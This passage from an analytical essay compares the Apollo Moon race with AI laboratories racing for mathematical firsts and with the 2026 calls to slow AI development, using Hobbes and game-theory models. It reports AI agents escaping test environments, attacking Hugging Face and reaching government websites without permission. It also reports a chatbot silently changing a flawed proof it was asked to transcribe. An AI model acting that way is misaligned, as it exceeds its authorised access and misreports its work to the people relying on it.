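It is less clear what Kennedy would have done if he had known that the Soviets were holding back. According to NASA, in late 1962 they hadn't yet committed themselves to a landing and didn't believe that the Americans were serious about one, but Kennedy didn't know this. In September 1963 he told Webb it would be much better if the two of them knew whether the Soviets were going to the Moon, and when. He also expected Congress to attack the budget unless "the Russians did something dramatic", so the money depended partly on Soviet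 success. But even if the Soviets had promised not to go to the Moon, the United States would still have been behind because of Gagarin's flight. Kennedy would probably have continued, perhaps more slowly, until the country had a triumph of its own.

The Americans landed in July 1969. NASA cancelled three later landings in 1970, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. Apollo cost roughly $25 billion. The cancelled flights could have gathered much more science for a small fraction of what the country had already spent, but they couldn't make it first again. Cancelling them fits a race for standing, but it would also fit a government that was short of money during the Vietnam War and had nearly lost the crew of Apollo 13, so the cancellations are weaker evidence than the tapes.

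### Prestige as a way to win allies

Perhaps Kennedy wanted prestige only because it would win allies and deter the Soviet Union. Hobbes allowed for this when he wrote that reputation of power is power. Johnson argued in his reply that other nations would side with the country they expected to be "the winner in the long run", whatever they thought of American ideals, and that they increasingly judged this by feats in space. *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* likewise attributes the decision to a need to restore American credibility. In the same month as Gagarin's flight, US-backed Cuban exiles had failed to overthrow Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs.

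The 1962 meeting gives this reading some support. Kennedy said that space wouldn't deserve its priority "except for the defense implications", and that the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system". Webb suggested that the United States might have done less well in the Cuban missile crisis a month earlier if John Glenn hadn't already orbited the Earth and shown what American technology could do. Kennedy agreed and called such flights dramatic evidence of preeminence.

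Deterrence is still a poor explanation for the choice of the Moon. Webb and McNamara had written that projects of this kind might affect military strength "only indirectly if at all". Deterrence also does not explain why six months mattered so much, since a rocket that can reach the Moon shows the same technical ability whether it arrives just before a rival's or just after.

The tape from September 18, 1963, weakens the military explanation further. It records Kennedy looking for a security argument two years after he chose to go to the Moon, which he wouldn't have needed to do if security had been his reason for going. Support for Apollo was falling, a House committee had cut NASA's budget, and former president Dwight Eisenhower had called the project "nuts". Kennedy told Webb that unless the Soviets did something spectacular, they could defend Apollo only by giving it "a national security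 rather than a prestige label", as The Space Review reports. He wanted to justify the spending with a military use because otherwise "it does look like a stunt", in the version quoted by JFK Library (2011). Webb was willing to argue that the whole civilian programme had military uses, but he warned Kennedy that McNamara would not support that claim.

The wish to impress other countries is a much better supported motive, since Kennedy's advisers gave it as a reason before he decided. Apollo was still a race for glory in Hobbes's sense, because glory concerns how others value you, and people can want to be valued for practical reasons. A government that only wanted friends might have settled for weather and communications satellites, which would have helped other countries directly. At one of Johnson's meetings, a State Department official named Farley called a communications network the best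 short-range target. Kennedy thought such things desirable, "but they can wait". He may have thought they would impress nobody, or he may simply have wanted to win, and the documents don't show which.

### How concern for standing breaks an assurance game

If neither government had cared about looking better than the other, each would have most preferred that both save their money, and the two would have been in an assurance game. Piirimäe gives a general reason for preferring mutual restraint to pressing on alone. A party that breaks an agreement gains a quick advantage but loses the trust of people whose help it will need later.

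Taylor's formula, which adds a concern for being ahead, reduces to a simple subtraction:

utility = own payoff − α × rival's payoff

Starting from payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, each party values the outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for a party | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| It presses on alone | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both press on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |

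If both parties hold back, each gets 4, an outcome worth 4 − 4α to each. A party that presses on alone gets 3 while its rival gets 1, which is worth 3 − α to the party pressing on. Pressing on alone is therefore better when α exceeds one third, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

Glory can thus undo a peace that fear alone would allow. A weaker concern for standing also does damage. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival holds back is at least

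(1 + α) ÷ (2 − 2α)

That chance is 50% when α is 0, 61% when α is 0.1 and 75% when α is 0.2. When α is one third, a party needs complete certainty. Peace between two governments could therefore break down because both had become slightly prouder, even if their intelligence about each other had not changed.

One proud country is enough to start the race. Suppose one has an α of 0.5 and the other doesn't care about standing. The proud one presses on whatever the other does. The other then gets 2 by pressing on and only 1 by holding back, so it races too, although it would have been glad not to. Outsiders who saw both countries racing might well conclude that both wanted to be first.

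At an α of 1 the game is zero-sum: when one side gets 2, the other gets −2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0, because the two sides are level either way. Neither side would therefore gain from an enforceable treaty, whereas both would in the prisoner's dilemma at an α of 0.5.

The same applies to cost. If both countries spend $20 billion, each is poorer but the gap between them hasn't changed, so a government with an α of 1 wouldn't mind the expense. A government with an α of 0.5 would count half of it. Kennedy complained that Apollo would wreck the budget and starve domestic programmes, so his α was well below 1.

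The offer of a joint flight fits this too. Arriving together would leave no gap between the two sides, so a side that cared only about the gap would refuse whenever it thought it had more than an even chance of winning. Khrushchev refused in 1961, when he was ahead. By 1963, when Kennedy made the offer in public, his side was catching up, but he was also worried about the cost. A side that cares about the cost can prefer a joint flight even when it expects to win.

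The model's weakness is that it subtracts one party's payoff from another's. Piirimäe acknowledges that standard game theory, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out, doesn't allow such comparisons. There, a party's numbers describe only its own preferences, and their scale is arbitrary. If we double all the rival's payoffs, to 8, 6, 4 and 2, the rival will make the same choices. But mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 8α to the first party, and pressing on alone is worth 3 − 2α. The threshold falls from one third to one sixth, although only the scale of the rival's payoffs has changed.

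We can avoid part of this problem by measuring the gap in something that both sides can count. For Kennedy, one such measure was the weight that each country's rockets could lift. Six days before his death, he learned at Cape Canaveral that a launch planned for December would give the United States the lead in lifting capacity for the first time, and The Space Review credits the visit with restoring his enthusiasm. Still, nobody can say how many pounds in orbit were worth a billion dollars to him or to Khrushchev. We can use α to reason about pride, but no one has measured it for either government.

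### Apollo and Sputnik in arguments about AI

American officials have used the space race to argue for speed in AI. In its action plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the country must win the AI race, just as it had won the space race. Sputnik usually serves as a warning. When DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", meaning that a rival had caught the country off guard.

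Others, including Altman in 2015 and the commission that advised Congress in 2024, have preferred the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The two precedents suit different motives. The Manhattan Project began from fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and it worked in secret, whereas Apollo needed an audience to serve its purpose. But people often choose these names just to suggest a large budget and urgency, so the choice is only weak evidence of what they want.

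Apollo is an awkward precedent for supporters of an AI race. They fear that losing to China would put the United States at its mercy, but losing the Moon race to the Soviet Union would have been an embarrassment without that danger. Kennedy's search for a security label is also a reason to be cautious about official appeals to national security, since a government can adopt them after deciding to race for something else. The action plan also leaves out that Kennedy spent his last weeks preparing for a joint Moon landing with the Soviet Union.

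## AI laboratories racing to claim firsts

Kennedy needed an audience for Apollo, and AI companies also pursue achievements that the public can watch. Since 2025, their sharpest disputes over who came first have been about mathematics. Solving a famous old problem earns almost nothing directly, and everyone can see who published first, so mathematics is a good place to look for glory as a motive, though a company may also want fame because it helps sales.

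### The Olympiad dispute of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In 2025 the organisers invited AI companies to test their systems on the same problems for the first time, according to The Sizzle, an Australian technology newsletter. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that their system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

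OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade each proof and accepted a score only when all three agreed. The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's answers by the standards they apply to students (Luong and Lockhart, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, 2025). The IMO confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

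*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, July 19, right after the closing ceremony and before the party. DeepMind waited until Monday. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the IMO board had asked it and the other leading participants to hold their results until July 28.

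Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had respected the board's original request to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said a board member had asked OpenAI only to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. The programmer Simon Willison quotes both men. An IMO coordinator disputed that OpenAI had waited even that long.

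Most of this is consistent if the July 28 request went only to companies working officially with the IMO, since OpenAI was not one of them. DeepMind then got permission to publish a week early. OpenAI got attention by announcing two days before DeepMind, whose result was officially certified.

### The mathematical claims of 2026

OpenAI had a worse embarrassment that October, when it claimed to have solved problems whose solutions had already been published. Tech Jack Solutions names Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as the main critic who documented the errors. In May 2026 an OpenAI model did solve an Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company first sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians,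 and Bloom helped verify it.

The largest claim so far concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were working together privately on the question. On August 15, using several companies' AI models, they solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. They checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each logical step, and began rewriting it so people could read it.

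On September 1 OpenAI heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it started its newest internal model on all those still open. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a solution after 88 hours, and that formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. The company announced the result on September 8. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

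OpenAI says it contacted the two men on September 6, believing that they also had a Navier–Stokes proof, and offered a joint announcement that recognised their priority. Buckmaster says OpenAI wanted Alpöge left off a paper because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force on the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* quotes him as saying that he knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they published it.

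The rivalry hurried the Euler paper. Buckmaster apologised for its quality, saying he would have preferred to spend weeks making it readable but outside pressure had prevented this.

In October OpenAI released mathematical work by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI) counts 706 significant results. On October 26 OpenAI said it had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound.

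On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. That day, he and Buckmaster also claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

### What others have checked

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the statement and the proof as correct a day after its release. Hardly anyone, not even Alpöge, understands the proof yet. He admits that Claude worked out parts of the argument that are outside his expertise.

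OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also comes with Lean code, but the code doesn't match the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found different estimates, and sometimes different arguments for them. At one point the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the code uses five and so proves a weaker result.

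Bastounis and colleagues also show how a written proof and its Lean version can come to differ. They gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. So a written argument may be wrong even when a Lean certificate shows that its theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

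There is less evidence for judging many of the October manuscripts. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection have Lean versions, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). On November 10, five outside physicists said they were satisfied with the Yang–Mills result after checking that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that the 1,147-page written proof was still secret and that the committee didn't claim to understand it fully.

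The claim about unforced Navier–Stokes is the least secure of the Millennium claims. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, as of late November nobody outside the team had checked it, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge for the Riemann proof. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

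### Announcing early or checking first

Suppose two laboratories are working on the same problem and the credit for solving it is worth 10. Each can announce early, with a 60% chance of being right, or check first, with a 90% chance. Whether one is right is independent of whether the other is. If they announce at the same time and both are right, they split the credit. If one announces early and is right while the other is still checking, it takes all the credit and the other announces nothing. A laboratory that announces a false proof loses *c*.

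If both announce early, a laboratory that is right gets 5 when its rival is also right and 10 when it isn't, or 7 on average. The average payoffs are

both announce early = 0.6 × 7 − 0.4*c* = 4.2 − 0.4*c*

both check = 0.9 × 5.5 − 0.1*c* = 4.95 − 0.1*c*

announcing early while the rival checks = 6 − 0.4*c*

checking while the rival announces early = 0.4 × (9 − 0.1*c*) = 3.6 − 0.04*c*

The 0.4 in the last line is the chance that the early claim is false, the only case in which the slower laboratory still has something to announce.

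| Average payoff to a laboratory | False claim costs nothing | False claim costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| It announces early, rival checks | 6 | 5.2 |
| Both announce early | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| It checks, rival announces early | 3.6 | 3.52 |

When false claims carry no penalty, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both laboratories rush and get 4.2 each, though each would get 4.95 if both checked. The game becomes chicken when the penalty, *c*, rises above 1.67, the point where rushing against a rival that rushes (4.2 − 0.4*c*) yields the same as checking (3.6 − 0.04*c*). At a penalty of 2, checking is slightly better than rushing against such a rival. Above 3.5, checking is best whatever the rival does.

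OpenAI's behaviour roughly fits this. After its public mistake in October 2025, another would have hurt its reputation more, and in May 2026 it showed its proof to outsiders before announcing it. But a single change could have other causes, and by September the company was in a hurry again.

If a computer can check a proof in Lean in 17 hours, an early claim may be as reliable as a slow one. If early and slow claims are both right 90% of the time, announcing early against a rival that waits is worth 9 − 0.1*c*, compared with 4.95 − 0.1*c* for waiting too. The penalty for a mistake, *c*, lowers both values equally, so no penalty would persuade a laboratory to wait. If both laboratories rush, each gets 4.95 − 0.1*c*, the same as if both had waited.

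Machine checking removes much of the risk of being wrong, and with it a good reason for the laboratories to slow down. Their haste then burdens the mathematicians who have to read the results rather than the laboratories themselves, since the time saved would have gone into making a correct proof intelligible. At the Royal Society in October, many mathematicians complained about papers that people can barely follow, according to Hindustan Times.

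The rush can also spread to people who don't use AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis by hand, and a colleague made it public hours after Alpöge's announcement. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo considers the 940-page manuscript far from ready.

### What coming second costs scientists

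In the model, a correct runner-up gets nothing, a harsher outcome than in ordinary science. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) measured the loss from finishing second in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their completed structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, usually before publishing, and the archive keeps each one hidden until its release. Hill and Stein could therefore find races in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either result was public.

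The losing teams were about 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Structural biologists surveyed expected larger losses, so some of the pressure to hurry may come from an exaggerated fear of being second.

If we divide the credit of 10 in the same proportion as those citations, the first correct laboratory gets 5.56 and the second 4.44. Suppose false claims still carry no penalty. Against a careful rival, checking is now worth 4.95 and announcing early only 3.6. Against a hasty rival, checking is worth 6 and announcing early 4.2. Checking is therefore better against either rival, as long as the runner-up gets at least about 2 of the 10. Newspapers may give the runner-up less than that for a Millennium problem, but other scientists seem more generous.

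In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied how racing affects the quality of scientific work. They used the archive's objective measures of quality, such as how closely a proposed protein structure fits the experimental data. The structures that looked most important beforehand attracted more competing teams, who finished them faster but at lower quality. This pattern was weaker among research groups whose job was to fill the archive rather than to publish first. The difficulty of important proteins therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, and competition for credit seems to cause at least part of it.

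### Who will claim AGI

Other people can eventually check a mathematical claim, but there is no agreed test for AGI. In their 2015 emails, Altman told Musk that somebody other than Google should build AGI first. By 2025, company leaders were making such statements publicly. That January, Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it.

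The following month Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the staff working on its Gemini models that the final race to AGI had begun and that Google could win it if they worked harder. The New York Times reported his memo, which recommended working about 60 hours a week. Brin was trying to motivate employees, and describing a race with a winner was useful for that, so the memo may be weak evidence of what he wanted himself.

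Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took the opposite view that February. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said he would look for much faster economic growth instead. He also had a commercial reason to be sceptical, because Microsoft stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

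The arguments about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much claims about a model depend on how it is tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses to compare different companies' systems. The score was 99.9% with other software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

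In the model of the credit race, *c* is what a laboratory loses when others show that its claim was false. Nobody can show that a claim to have built AGI is false while each company chooses its own definition of the term. The expected penalty for claiming AGI too soon is therefore small, and the game between the companies is close to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Fame as an aim and as a means

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a problem with a $1 million prize and says it doesn't intend to claim the money, so direct gain can't explain the spending. The company said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. Willison thinks it heard the rumours and saw an opportunity to demonstrate its latest model. Either purpose required publicity, so the effort fails the test of secrecy, much as Apollo did.

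But publicity has commercial uses. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interviewer recalls that Altman's slides already included an Olympiad gold medal when he pitched to the firm in 2021. So OpenAI was using the prospect of the medal to attract investors four years before claiming it. Sutskever had also written in 2016 that publishing results helped with recruitment. A famous proof, such as one of the Riemann hypothesis, may also persuade customers, even though they don't need the result for their business.

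The race for credit can also drive customers away. Buckmaster was paying OpenAI for the tools he used in his research, and the company concedes it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use helped improve its models. A mathematician who worries that a supplier might compete for the same result has a good reason to buy from someone else. If OpenAI wanted fame only to increase sales, it took a considerable risk of alienating the people most likely to be impressed.

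Anthropic's part in the Riemann announcement looks less planned. Alpöge found the proof late on November 15, four days before the company's shares began trading, and asked Dario Amodei whether he could make it public. He published it on November 20. Announcing it before the sale would have done more to help sell the shares, although legal limits on publicity at such times may have prevented that. The company declined to comment on the proof. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by November 24 the shares had fallen as low as $76, below their initial price of $83. The publicity didn't keep the price up, but the whole market was in trouble, so the fall doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the proof.

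Alpöge admitted the timing was "horrible" and wrote, "I just could not live if I waited even longer", according to Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher*. The company's need for money does not easily explain this. Alpöge may have wanted credit, or been excited to have found the answer to a question that mathematicians have asked since 1859.

The companies seem to want fame mainly as a way to impress investors and sell models. Their employees can want it for its own sake, and the companies benefit when they do. But a public triumph may also alarm people. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, comparing the Riemann proof to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". A rival government that saw it that way would have more reason to fear the companies, even if the companies had only wanted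 admiration.

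## The 2026 calls to slow down: who gives way first

While OpenAI and Anthropic competed over mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026, the heads of both companies were calling for slower AI development. They said that AI was gaining abilities faster than anyone could make it safe, but, roughly as in a game of chicken, neither wanted to slow down while the other went on.

### The first pauses and Amodei's proposal

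Anthropic had already held back one model, Mythos. Amodei later wrote that the company had kept it from release between February and June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* by the sceptical Tech Trenches.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that the company was also slowing releases. OpenAI paused again in September. The pauses followed incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments, attacked the AI company Hugging Face and reached government websites without permission.

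Researchers were also resigning and issuing public warnings. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to his staff about arranging a voluntary pause with rival companies.

That weekend Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might exist within 6–12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers. Now he thought an extra year or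 two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but made no such commitment to limit its rate of progress. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination would need government support because they were legally difficult.

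### How the rivals replied

Altman accepted the idea at once. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and promised that OpenAI would let evaluators in too. Musk answered "Dario is right" (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). He later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Hassabis also expressed support (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

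On September 14 Altman wrote that the pacing he was agreeing to meant accepting slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, but not stopping. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. OpenAI was already writing a "safety case", an argument that the work would be safe, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable.

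Governments were less receptive. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the technology under American control.

### What the companies had done by December

In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assess its models and safety practices. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are giving evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

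AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models. However, releases are poor evidence of the current pace of research, because a company may have finished training a model months before releasing it.

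On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later ones more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security, and that more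 than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the delay.

Altman and Brockman published their own essay a few hours later. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and said companies could loosen these limits as safety methods improved. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they also said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often made such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had similar standards. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

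OpenAI suggested measuring a model's abilities partly by perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures and that the measure misses the gains from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders can't check them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026).

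### Hobbes's state of nature as chicken

Some readers of Hobbes think that people in the state of nature are also playing chicken. In *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss*, Slomp and La Manna (1996) give each person a choice between fighting and avoiding a fight. In Slomp's ranking, as Piirimäe describes it, each person would most like to dominate a rival who avoids the fight, followed by peaceful independence, then subjection, and lastly war.

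Slomp and La Manna change ordinary chicken in two ways. Neither player knows how strongly the other desires glory, and violent death is infinitely bad. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the other player will fight, fighting carries an infinite expected loss, so each player has a reason to avoid it. But if each is then certain that the other will avoid a fight, attacking is safe and brings mastery, so both once again have a reason to attack.

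In the simple version with two known players, one person could always fight while the other always yielded, but two equals have no way to tell which of them should yield. Slomp and La Manna conclude that people in the state of nature cannot use reason to choose. They think game theory is more useful for persuading citizens who already have a government that civil war would be irrational.

Piirimäe objects that people as Hobbes describes them would rather fight than submit. Submission isn't safe, because a master can force his subjects to take greater risks defending him than they would have taken alone, and a man who delights in conquest may kill the people he has beaten. War doesn't mean certain death, so people have to compare the risks of fighting and submitting.

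Glory is the most important reason Piirimäe gives for why people refuse to give way. Giving way voluntarily is the clearest possible sign of inferiority, and Hobbes thinks even modest people refuse to let others undervalue them. He writes in *Leviathan* that "most men choose rather to hazard their life, than not to be revenged". Piirimäe argues that if people preferred subjection, the strong would soon rule the weak without much fighting, and Hobbes's war of every man against every man would not happen.

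Piirimäe is more convincing on *Leviathan*, since Hobbes is talking there about most men. Slomp and La Manna also draw on Hobbes's other books, where he repeatedly calls death the greatest natural evil. They find only a few scattered passages about people who think a life in dishonour or without liberty is not worth living.

A company that slows down may lose customers but stay independent. Hobbes's people lack this third possibility, which is much better than subjection. But some of OpenAI's founders feared that whoever built AGI first could become a dictator. Someone who believes that might prefer even a very dangerous race to giving way.

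### What humiliation does to the odds

Suppose two developers can each slow down or press on. If neither slows down, both will suffer a disaster, but if one does, the other can press on without causing one.

| Chicken with a shared disaster | Rival holds back | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Press on** | 4, 2 | −10, −10 |

Besides the two equilibria in which one side gives way, there is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side leaves its move to chance, at odds that make the other's two moves equally good. If *p* is the chance that the rival presses on, the average payoffs are

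holding back = 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*

pressing on = 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*

These are equal when 13*p* = 1. Each developer therefore presses on with a probability of 1/13, or about 8%. Both press on about 0.6% of the time, and both hold back about 85% of the time. Executives don't choose at random, but we can also read *p* as each side's uncertainty about what the other will do.

Now suppose that giving way alone is humiliating, at a cost of *h*. Holding back while the rival presses on is worth 2 − *h* instead of 2, and the probability becomes

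*p* = 1 ÷ (13 − *h*)

| Cost of humiliation | Chance that each presses on | Chance that both press on | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 20% | 4% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 33% | 11% | −0.7 |
| 11 | 50% | 25% | −3 |
| Above 12 | 100% | 100% | −10 |

A humiliation penalty of 8 raises the chance that each side presses on to 1/5 and makes disaster about seven times as likely. If the penalty is above 12, giving way alone is worse than disaster. Pressing on is then better whatever the rival does, so chicken becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but they show how a shared disaster can make the game chicken and how glory makes yielding worse. The danger also grows slowly at first and then very fast, so a little more pride can do far more harm between rivals who are already proud than between modest ones.

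A worse disaster gives developers more reason to give way. If its payoff is −100 instead of −10, developers who feel no humiliation press on only about 1% of the time, and humiliation has to lower a developer's payoff by more than 102 to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

Pride can benefit a developer whose rival isn't proud. The rival does best to hold back if it knows that the proud developer would rather face disaster than give way. The proud developer then gets 4 and the rival gets 2. Piirimäe describes a similar advantage in Hobbes's state of nature, where a man who attacks those who slight him teaches onlookers to avoid him. People who really care less about death can keep up such a reputation better than those who only pretend. But the reputation helps only while such people are few, because when two of them meet, neither gives way.

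The table assumes that one developer can safely press on alone. The incident that alarmed Amodei makes this doubtful, because all the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. If a lone developer has more than a 1 in 14 chance of causing the disaster, pressing on alone is worth less than 3. Holding back is then better whatever the rival does, as long as nobody feels humiliated. Piirimäe describes Patrick Neal's reading of the state of nature, which reaches the same result because people there find any outcome involving aggression unacceptably dangerous. A developer that believed this about AI would slow down without asking anyone else to. Amodei doesn't go that far. He thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

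### Exploiting, matching or refusing the offer

When one developer offers to slow down and its rival believes the offer, the rival's response should depend on its motive. A rival that wants gain should press on, because it gets 4 by continuing alone and only 3 if both slow down. A rival that only fears being overtaken should match the offer. A rival that cares about glory should refuse to be seen yielding, especially to a competitor that has taken the credit for the idea.

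Google's response best fits the motive of gain. Hassabis supported the proposal, and his company then released four frontier models in about a month. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". But Google may have slowed other work privately, and it had never promised to stop releasing models. Musk's remark that research wouldn't slow also fits gain, since he could agree with Amodei in public without giving anything up.

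Fear of a rival could explain why Altman quickly matched the promise to let evaluators in, but a company can do that without training its models any more slowly. The September pause is better evidence of OpenAI's motives, because the company stopped work that mattered to it without knowing what its rivals were doing. Fear of a rival doesn't require going that far, and fear of its own models would explain the pause more easily.

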